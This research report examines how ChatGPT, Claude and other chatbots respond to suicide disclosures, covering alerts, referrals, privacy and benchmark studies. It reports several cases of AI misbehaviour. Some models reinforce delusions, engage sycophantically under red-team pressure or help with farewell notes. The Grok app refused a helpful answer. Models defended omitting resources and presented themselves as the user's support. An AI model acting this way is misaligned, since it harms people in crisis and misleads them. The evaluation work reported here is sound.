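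ChatGPT's parent alerts seem to miss a lot. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the overall count from Common Sense Media's October assessment. The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's latest message is. The activation delay that OpenAI cites could explain the lack of alerts on brand-new accounts, but less easily on those linked for longer. OpenAI may also have set a high threshold to avoid frightening parents needlessly. It hasn't published that threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart.

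Alerts also require the teenager to have a linked parent. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers without one still get the teen version of ChatGPT, but nobody receives alerts. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink at any time, although the parent is told if the teenager does. The link and the alerts end once OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older.

**Trusted Contact.** Adults can set up something similar for themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, the company describes the sequence:

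1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
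4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with advice on how to check in but no transcript.

The second step matters because the user learns that someone may hear about the conversation and has a chance to speak to that person first. This may be better for both of them than an unexpected message from a company.

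Trusted Contact works only for people who switch it on, and many may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature during setup. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption has been good, though the company gave no numbers. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the feature is limited to personal accounts, so it doesn't cover someone who confides in ChatGPT through a work account.

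The suicide prevention specialists NPR interviewed liked the idea of the feature more than how it was set up. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought it would be ideal to offer it to everyone before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, had held focus groups where people who struggle with suicidal thoughts asked for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman of the University of Alabama was more doubtful that it would help people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and she wasn't sure a chatbot could help them overcome that belief.

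Trusted Contact falls somewhat short of a warm handoff because it only alerts a friend or relative, who may not know what to do.

### Why most alarms are false

Real cases are rare, which limits what a company can safely do with a flag. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of every 1,000,000 users show real signs. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

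| | Real signs | No real signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| **Not flagged** | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| **Total** | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are correct, which leaves about seven false alarms for every true one. An automatic response to each flag is therefore worthwhile only if it helps the one person in danger more than it burdens the seven others.

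A banner easily passes that test, because seven people close a box they don't need and one person gets a phone number they might call. A police visit almost certainly fails it. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience and others that sending emergency responders can be fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people already avoid telling anyone for fear of involuntary hospitalisation. If users came to expect that a chatbot might call the police, some of those most at risk would probably stop disclosing, and the chatbot could no longer detect their risk.

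Even correct flags aren't all emergencies. A correct flag means that someone has disclosed suicidal thoughts or plans, but that person may not be about to act on them. Litman's estimate implies that even most people at high risk will not die by suicide in the next couple of years.

A better classifier would help, but for half the flags in this example to be right, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14% without missing any more people. Adding a second check is more practical. Suppose human reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones. About 1,283 true flags and 499 false alarms would remain, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. However, the system would miss about 217 people instead of 75, because reviewers would reject some true flags.

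Human review at this scale would also require a large staff. With one billion weekly users, the same detector would produce about 11.4 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 24,000 people working full time. OpenAI describes a small team, so it must be sending reviewers only a tiny fraction of what a banner-level detector would flag. Restricting alerts to linked teenagers and enrolled adults reduces the load. A stricter threshold would reduce it further, but would also leave more cases without an alert, as Common Sense Media's testers found.

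### Calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

This has probably not changed for adults. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI says that it notifies law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it says that it provides crisis resources, encourages them to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directs them to seek emergency help. The company neither repeats its earlier statement about the police nor announces a new policy. The new feature for adults is Trusted Contact.

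OpenAI's policy for minors is less clear. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user* quotes a pledge from OpenAI that if a minor shows signs of distress, it would try to reach the parents and, failing that, "contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". ConsumerAffairs reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested that alerting authorities may be reasonable when minors express suicidal intent. But according to *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI was still deciding how and when to do this when it launched the controls in September 2025. Its October 2026 help page describes notices to parents in some detail and advises parents to call emergency services if their child is in danger, but doesn't mention OpenAI making such a call itself. OpenAI may have a procedure that it doesn't publicise, but families shouldn't rely on one.

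In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no other company that escalated self-harm cases to law enforcement or direct human support. Anthropic's protocol doesn't mention contacting the police or anyone the user knows.

A referral can still lead to emergency services indirectly. Helplines generally keep conversations confidential, but Anthropic tells users on its help page that a responder may break confidentiality if there is an immediate, serious safety risk, and will typically try to work with the caller first. A responder who has just talked with the caller is much better placed to make that decision than a classifier or a reviewer who has only read the chat.

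That safeguard depends on the user making contact. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT and hiding the depth of her distress from her family, closest friend and therapist. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. In such cases, the chatbot may hold the only record that someone is in danger, and if its policy is never to contact anyone, nobody will act on that record. This supports a warm handoff at least as much as a police call. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing suicide risk. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT, but it didn't list one among its safeguards in May 2026.

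### Guessing the user's age

OpenAI decides who might receive an alert based on whether it thinks the user is a child, so a mistake about age can make the rest of the system fail.

OpenAI estimates users' ages with a machine learning model. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, the model uses the account's age, when the user is active, patterns of use, conversation topics and the user's stated age. OpenAI's policy is to treat users as teenagers when their age is unclear, so it lets misclassified adults verify their age through a third-party service.

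In testing, the system erred in the opposite direction. The Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days, and none switched to the teen version, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A real 13-year-old with such an account would have no parental alerts, which OpenAI offers only on teen accounts, and could set up a Trusted Contact only by continuing to pass as an adult.

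Anthropic tries to identify minors and remove them. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review. In December 2025, the company was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is a minor. This approach is simpler than running a separate teen product, but a 16-year-old who discloses suicidal thoughts to Claude and mentions their age could lose access to the chatbot they confided in, with no parent or other adult informed. Anthropic doesn't explain how it handles closing the account of a user who has recently been in crisis.

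### The privacy objection

To detect disclosures, a company has to scan conversations, including those of the great majority of users who never make one. After OpenAI described its review process in August 2025, heise online concluded in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that the company is apparently always reading, and asked OpenAI whether it scans every chat.

Saltz and Leibowicz also raise concerns about privacy. People expect it when they discuss something as stigmatised as suicide, and clinicians are bound by legal rules about when to keep a disclosure confidential and when to share it. Chatbot conversations lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and users often can't tell how long a company keeps their disclosures or whether it trains models on them.

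The companies mainly reply that they share very little information. OpenAI leaves transcripts out of its alerts and doesn't let parents read their children's chats. OpenAI's reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and are subject to confidentiality requirements. Anthropic doesn't send conversations or account details to helplines or to Koko.

These protections are real, but they mostly limit what reaches people outside the company. They don't address objections to the scanning itself, or to a stranger at OpenAI reading what someone wrote while in distress. Trusted Contact addresses part of this concern because the user agrees in advance that an alert may be sent. Anthropic's banner addresses a different part because, by Anthropic's account, a flag leads only to an offer of help. As far as the companies' descriptions show, users can't turn off the scanning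 in either case.

Making detection more accurate can also reduce privacy. Because past behaviour is so informative, a detector that uses earlier disclosures should make fewer mistakes than one that uses only the current message, but it would have to store the most sensitive things a user has written. If the Youth AI Safety Institute is right that ChatGPT's parental alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, OpenAI may already have accepted some of this trade-off. The alerts could then miss a teenager who discloses a crisis in their first conversation.

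## Do different models respond alike when tested?

When a person openly discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, current models rarely encourage suicide and nearly always point to some kind of human help. They differ much more in how well they calm the person and in what they do when a message only hints at suicide.

Comparing the studies takes care because they define a good reply differently. Some test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous question, and others test whether it does what a clinician would want.

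### What the 2025 tests found

In August 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions about suicide, ranging from national statistics to the lethality of an attempt. Thirteen clinicians had rated the risk of answering each question directly on a five-point scale from very low to very high. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that the chatbots responded inconsistently to questions in the middle of that scale. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, adds that ChatGPT and Claude answered some of the questions about lethality.

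This design mostly measures whether a chatbot withholds information, so a chatbot that refused everything would look very cautious even if it treated the person asking badly.

Santos and colleagues looked at that treatment more directly. They had three clinicians check replies from six models to several kinds of high-risk disclosure for five behaviours:

- naming the risk explicitly
- expressing empathy or concern
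- encouraging the user to seek support in general
- giving a specific resource, such as a hotline number
- inviting the user to keep talking about the problem

The models differed most clearly on the last of these. According to Sentio's *Original Research*, a summary from the California university where some of the researchers work, only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further dialogue (both scored 0.83), while the other four models rarely or never did.

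*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) applied the same five criteria in more depth to a single model, OLMo-2-32b, whose code and training data are public. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one message at a time. The participants also rated each of the model's 829 replies.

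The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support. But it gave a specific resource only 41% of the time, and it invited the client to continue in just 14% of its replies. These invitations became rarer as the client revealed more, and by the seventh message the model was only 16% as likely to make one as at the start. Over the same messages it became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so it seems to have detected the risk but engaged less, rather than lost track of what the client had said. Judd and colleagues tested one model with five orderings of the risk factors, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

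Some smaller products failed at a more basic level by never directing suicidal users to emergency services. Pichowicz and colleagues sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, and 14 of the 29 never made that referral, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Even products marketed to people with mental health problems did not always refer users to these services.

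Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an October 2025 study in which general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five of the study's measures, which included empathy and recognising when to involve a professional. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that chatbots on every platform it tested missed warning signs in teenagers' messages, including signs of self-harm.

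### Harmful replies are now rare, but not equally rare

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation provides the broadest evidence of what has changed since then. It covered 77 model variants from eight developers, dating from May 2024 to July 2026, so the researchers could compare generations as well as companies. They created 157 simulated users, many deliberately difficult cases, and had them hold multi-turn conversations with the models. Automated judges scored the transcripts for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, such as helping with creative writing about suicide, are less clear-cut.

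The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, and they helped users connect with other people significantly more often than predecessors such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did. Transluce could test those older models only through their APIs because the developers had removed them from the apps. The responses people received in 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been somewhat better or worse than these results suggest.

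The remaining failures mostly occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. If someone asks for help with a farewell note, the model may focus on writing it well. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" the distress behind such requests. A reply that includes both the note and a hotline number is still worrying, but it is an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to produce the same material without any safety message.

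Transluce's evaluation also covered psychosis and mania, where its summary reports the widest gap between current models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for the earlier GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models all did better than these, but a user with delusions would still fare very differently depending on the model.

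*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) also found large differences on self-harm among five models, mostly smaller or older than those in the latest tests. The study collected three replies from each model to each of 2,046 user messages from public mental health datasets. A judge model rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table shows how often each model received the lowest rating.

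| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 nano** | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| **Grok 4 Fast** | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column looks reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. The second column is more relevant to disclosures, but it is based on only 139 messages.

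A low rate of harmful replies didn't always mean good support. GPT-4o mini often apologised for being unable to provide the help the user needed and recommended a professional. The judge placed 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation in the middle of the scale. DeepSeek V3.2 scored well, but its replies were formal and emotionally flat. Harmful replies from Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout typically began with a short caution and then provided the harmful content.

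All five models had trouble with indirect or ambiguous messages. Models sometimes labeled a message as a crisis but still answered it as an ordinary question, so the trouble wasn't only in spotting the risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an evaluation by the company Mpathic, where models were getting better at handling obvious crises but still tended to go along with users whose goals were dangerous.

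### Recognising a crisis is easier than acting on it

A reply can avoid harm without giving someone the help they need. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, measured how closely replies from 25 models matched a clinician's idea of a good one. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations covering 23 kinds of situation, from acute distress to the aftermath of an attempt.

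Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. They gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 based on how much it mattered in that conversation. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria on the checklist.

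Suppose a simplified checklist gives 20 points for naming a suitable crisis line, 15 for helping the user get through the next hour and 5 for acknowledging their exhaustion. A reply that omits only the crisis line would score 20 out of 40, or 50%.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often seemed to miss that the user was disclosing a crisis. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond. Models in the middle of the ranking are hard to tell apart. Across the whole ranking, only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically reliable.

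The differences are clearer when the score is split by type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Median model | Best model | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding moralising** | 98.2% | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| **Avoiding harmful content** | 94.5% | 97.0% | 2.5 |
| **Compassionate engagement** | 85.2% | 96.9% | 11.7 |
| **Identifying the crisis** | 82.5% | 93.3% | 10.7 |
| **Actionable resources** | 70.3% | 86.6% | 16.3 |
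| **De-escalation** | 46.0% | 74.6% | 28.6 |
| **Safety disclaimers** | 8.3% | 84.6% | 76.3 |

Models do best on tasks that mainly require restraint and worst on those that require an active step. Several scored above 85% on compassion but below 50% on de-escalation, which means helping to bring the person out of the crisis.

The low score for disclaimers probably matters less. The tool that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer criterion in every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. Clinicians also agreed with each other about disclaimers less than the automated judges agreed with clinicians.

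Nix reported in TIME that models often fail to refer users to help, a finding that appears to come from DistressBench. DistressBench found that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, the model still missed at least one resource action that the clinicians had asked for. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

Responses that missed one of these actions usually still offered help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with such a gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If that sample is representative, models offered no route in about 2% of the conversations they had recognised as a crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). They offered one in the other 98%, which is much closer to the 99.7% that Nepal and colleagues found for first replies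 than the TIME headline suggests.

The 2% doesn't cover every conversation. By the paper's counts, models met all the recognition criteria in roughly two-thirds of cases. In the rest, some models missed the crisis, while others may have responded to it without naming it. Clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress.

Models also didn't do much better as the situation became more urgent. Average scores were 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. Nepal and colleagues, though, found that models responded more strongly to more severe disclosures. The two results are compatible because a more severe disclosure requires a stronger response, so models can respond more strongly and still fall equally short.

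One of the systems returned no text in 7.5% of conversations because a filter blocked its reply. The filter was poorly targeted, blocking replies in 34.2% of conversations that fit a pattern of escalating distress but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A benchmark that rewarded refusals would have scored all of these blocked replies as successes.

### Longer conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. That October, it estimated that its newest model remained over 95% reliable in long conversations. Outside tests suggest that some models get worse as conversations lengthen, but they don't show that every model does.

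On DistressBench, models scored 74.2% in conversations with a single user message and 68.5% in longer ones. This difference doesn't establish that responses get worse as conversations continue, because nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, and they may also have been harder or had more demanding checklists. The benchmark also scores only the final reply. In 21% of the multi-turn cases with a resource gap that Rein and colleagues examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier and didn't repeat it at the end. This counts as a failure, though some users might prefer not to be given the same number twice.

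Rein and colleagues tried to measure the decline directly by having clinicians label each reply in sequence, but dropped the attempt when the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance. The same clinicians agreed reasonably well on the final replies alone, so judging exactly when a conversation goes wrong seems to be much harder than judging a single reply.

The team also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to provoke failures in one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often sycophantic engagement. Emotional dependency and reinforcement of psychosis were also common. This shows that persistent pressure can make a model fail even if it passes conventional refusal tests. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the results don't measure how often ordinary users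 would encounter them.

Another study compared models from four companies over more than 100 turns with a simulated user who was depressed and increasingly detached from reality. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on, while the less safe ones became less reliable. Nicholls, one of the researchers, said one lab's models could largely maintain safety throughout, and argued in comments reported by IBTimes UK that other models' failures must therefore come from specific engineering and alignment choices, not from a flaw in the technology. Nicholls seems right that the decline isn't inevitable if some models can avoid it, but one simulated user isn't enough to establish which companies have solved the problem.

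"Decline" can also mean different things. OLMo-2-32b stopped inviting the user to talk, and the less safe models in the 100-turn study went along with harmful ideas. Claude Opus 5.5, in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, stopped giving the referral but kept asking about safety. A single score for "safety over time" would hide these differences, and fixing one problem could make another worse. For example, a model trained never to drop a referral might repeat it so often that the user stops talking.

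### Apps and developer interfaces

Most of these tests used APIs rather than the apps most people use. Two 2026 studies compared APIs with apps directly and reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused RAND's 30 questions. In March 2026, they asked each question 100 times on each of the public web versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, and 100 times on each underlying model through an API without a system prompt. They counted how many of the 30,000 replies answered the question directly. An indirect reply could be a refusal, a redirection to a crisis service or a general safety message.

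| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| **High** | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| **All 30 questions** | 77.4% | 62.2% |

By this measure, the apps were clearly more restrictive than the APIs, except for Gemini, whose app answered 76.7% of questions directly, compared with 71.0% for its API. When apps directly answered questions in the two riskiest groups, they also included a crisis referral more often (73.9% of answers, compared with 64.4% through APIs).

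Transluce, by contrast, found that apps were generally no safer, apart from their resource banners. Much of this is probably because the studies measured different things. An app can block more dangerous questions, as Cantor and colleagues found, without being better at noticing distress during a conversation, which matters for many of Transluce's 14 behaviours. The studies also tested different models, and companies change their apps often.

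More restriction isn't always safer. One of the 30 questions came from a user who said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, so a direct answer is the helpful response. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama each gave one at least 90 times out of 100 in their apps. The Grok app never did, although the Grok model answered directly all 100 times through the API. Something in xAI's app apparently replaced a helpful reply with a refusal, a redirection or a generic message. For the person asking, this is probably the most important difference between products in the study, and testing only through the API would not have revealed it.

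Outsiders can't fully explain such differences. Cantor and colleagues note that Anthropic and xAI publish their chatbots' system prompts, while Meta and OpenAI don't, and that other layers of protection are even less visible. Operators who build a game or tutoring app on one of these models usually start from the less restricted version and may lack the clinical knowledge to add suitable protections.

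### What simulated users and automated judges can show

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, partly because researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a model they suspect is unsafe. Simulation also lets them test dozens of models with the same simulated person and history, which is impossible with real users because no two people have the same conversation.

Some simulations are more lifelike than others. Arnaiz-Rodriguez used single messages without conversation history. The users in DistressBench follow a fixed script, so they can't become more desperate after a cold reply or calmer after a good one. Transluce generated its users' messages during the conversation and used anonymised patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude chats to make them more realistic. But it designed many of its users as difficult cases, so its rates don't estimate how often the same things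 happen among the public.

Evidence from real conversations is still limited. Louie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call reports of chatbots contributing to self-harm and delusions anecdotal, and note that it has been unclear how users and chatbots interact in such cases. One anecdote suggests that the problem with fiction also occurs outside simulations. Schwettmann told Axios that while she was working on the evaluation, a friend showed her fiction Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide.

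The studies show how closely models follow what clinicians recommend, but none measures whether a reply made anyone safer. How useful that is depends on whether the recommendations are right for a chatbot.

Reading tens of thousands of conversations by hand isn't feasible, so researchers use language models to score them. They usually check the scores with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On DistressBench, the panel of three judge models reached a kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians themselves. The higher kappa doesn't mean the panel is more expert than a clinician, since the panel decides by majority vote, which evens out individual errors.

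Arnaiz-Rodriguez's judge was less consistent. Its ratings fell within one point of the human ratings 84% of the time, while two human raters came that close to each other 95% of the time. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also one of the five models under test, but it gave its own replies the lowest average rating of the five, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured them.

A checklist can have flaws even when a judge applies it accurately. On DistressBench, longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length would move it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too large, since including a crisis line or a safety plan also makes a reply longer. Still, someone in acute distress might not read 747 words. Rein and colleagues found only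 a weak link between a model's score and clinicians' overall opinion of its replies, and they don't treat the score as a measure of the care a person receives.

Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a model gives no harmful reply in 400 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests, for 95% confidence). With more than a million people a week disclosing to ChatGPT alone, even a much lower rate would affect many of them. It is therefore hard for these studies to show that any model is safe enough, though they can show that one model is much worse than another.

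Finally, the results mostly apply to English speakers. DistressBench's criteria for resources are also based on crisis services in the United States, so a model can score well without being able to find the right service in other countries.

### Which behaviours have converged?

A reasonable test of convergence is whether the typical model performs about as well as the best one. By that standard, current models have converged on not moralising and, for open disclosures, on not producing harmful content. They also converge on mentioning some form of human help, at least in the first reply, and have nearly converged on expressing compassion.

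Models haven't converged on de-escalation or on choosing the resource that fits the situation. The ten-refusal audit showed that they vary enormously in whether they keep recommending help after a refusal. Newer models are alike in their willingness to help with fiction and farewell notes that may concern the user's own death, but this is a shared weakness that doesn't belong in a baseline.

The remaining differences don't seem to come mainly from a lack of ability. For criteria that a model had failed, Rein and colleagues paired the model's own reply with one that met the criterion. In one test, the model had to choose the better message to send without seeing the criterion. In another, it saw the criterion and had to pick the reply that met it. Weighted by importance, 85% of the failures were cases where the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't choose it as the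 better message. The model was unable to tell the replies apart in only 4%.

Models often defended their omissions, especially of resources, where 39% of their explanations argued that the omission was right. Style partly explains this, since models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it than when a clinician had. But if models can mostly identify what the clinicians asked for and favor something else, developers could probably bring them much closer together through training. Developers would first have to decide whether the clinicians' checklist is the right target.

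## What do experts disagree about in the right response?

Clinicians, researchers and people who have been suicidal mostly agree that a chatbot should respond with compassion, tell the user how to reach human help and refuse to assist with self-harm. They disagree about how long it should keep talking, whether it should assess the user's risk, how it should handle ambiguous questions, and whether one response can suit everyone.

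### Hard stop or continued conversation?

Critics of the hard stop argue that it protects the company more than the user. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contends that some major chatbots are designed to minimise engagement with people in crisis to avoid legal and reputational damage. People with no other support are then left without help at that moment. Someone opening up for the first time may take a templated referral as a rejection and not try again.

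Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who has been suicidal herself, makes a similar point in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). She writes that refusing to discuss suicide encourages secrecy and stigma without making anyone stop wanting to die. She would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if it reliably avoids enabling or encouraging suicide.

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that if a company can be liable for any conversation later linked to a death, it will push a hotline at every sign of distress or cut the user off. They want lawmakers to consider liability shields. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest a narrower protection for developers who can show that they follow agreed design guidelines.

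The claim about companies' motives is largely an inference. Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the RAND study, told FOX 10 Phoenix only that one "could see how" risk-averse lawyers would want to refuse any question containing the word suicide. Several of Kaveladze's co-authors have worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot and could benefit from reduced liability. That is a reason to look closely at the proposed remedy, though it doesn't make the critique wrong.

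The critique also applies less to current models than to older ones. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user had refused help. The hard stops that remain probably come more from filters in the apps than from the models.

The case for handing over at once is that a chatbot can't do what a crisis may require. A doctor who believes a patient is in immediate danger has a duty to intervene and some means of doing so, while a chatbot can do little more than talk. Chatbots also still struggle when risk appears subtly or builds over a long conversation, according to Mpathic research covered in Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026). The psychiatrist Allen Frances, whom Freedenthal quotes, thinks people shouldn't discuss suicidal thoughts with chatbots at all, because a chatbot's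 tendency to validate can strengthen self-destructive ideas.

Nepal and colleagues provide some support for this side. They found that the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The sample was only 17 chatbots, several of them closely related, but the result suggests that a chatbot that simply keeps talking can end up replacing the people it should direct the user to.

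Experts who want an immediate referral can also want the conversation to continue. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent youth suicide, demands that chatbots route users to crisis lines or trained humans whenever warning signs appear. But it also criticises platforms for "abandoning or shutting them out", and it wants chatbots to help a young person make a safety plan on the spot. Kaveladze and colleagues want continued conversation to lead to human help, and they want the chatbot to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

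Few experts therefore defend a bare hard stop. The harder disagreement is over whether talking to a chatbot can be worthwhile support in its own right, particularly for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

Users rate refusals less negatively than critics describe them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate refusals in mental health conversations on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the midpoint. Both groups together expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). The sample was small and the refusals weren't all about suicide, but the results fit better with the claim that refusals hurt at the time than with the claim that they do lasting damage.

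### Do hotlines and handoffs work?

The value of an early referral depends on what happens next. People who contact a crisis line generally feel better afterwards. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible services for suicidal adults, 16 of them about phone or text services. Counsellor-run services consistently reduced distress or suicidal thoughts. On one American crisis chat, 45% of suicidal users said they felt less suicidal by the end.

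Most of these studies looked at short-term change and had no control group. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. An earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner), also found initial support for crisis lines but described the research as limited.

There is now some evidence about deaths as well. Researchers used death records from before the 988 line launched in July 2022 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without it. By the end of 2024, 35,529 had died, against a projected 39,901, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% below it in states with low uptake.

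That gap suggests that 988 helped, but the large shortfall in low-uptake states suggests that other things were also reducing deaths. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that the researchers couldn't say 988 was the sole cause.

None of this shows that a chatbot's referral gets people to call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. No one reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated at being repeatedly told to call and eventually went to sleep.

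Yet 60% of the respondents did take some constructive step:

- 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested.
- 20% sought professional care.
- 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should act as a bridge, helping people work out whom to contact and what to say rather than just giving them a number. The suicide prevention specialist Ursula Whiteside told Psychiatric Times (2025) that suicidal thinking resembles tunnel vision, in which hope and problem-solving are hard to reach. This kind of help might be useful because, in that state, even a simple phone call may take more planning than the person can manage alone.

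The survey can't show that referrals are useless, because only four respondents described active suicidal ideation and all of them had already chosen a chatbot over other help. Even if few people follow referrals, they could matter at ChatGPT's scale. If 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week acted on a referral, that would be 12,000 people.

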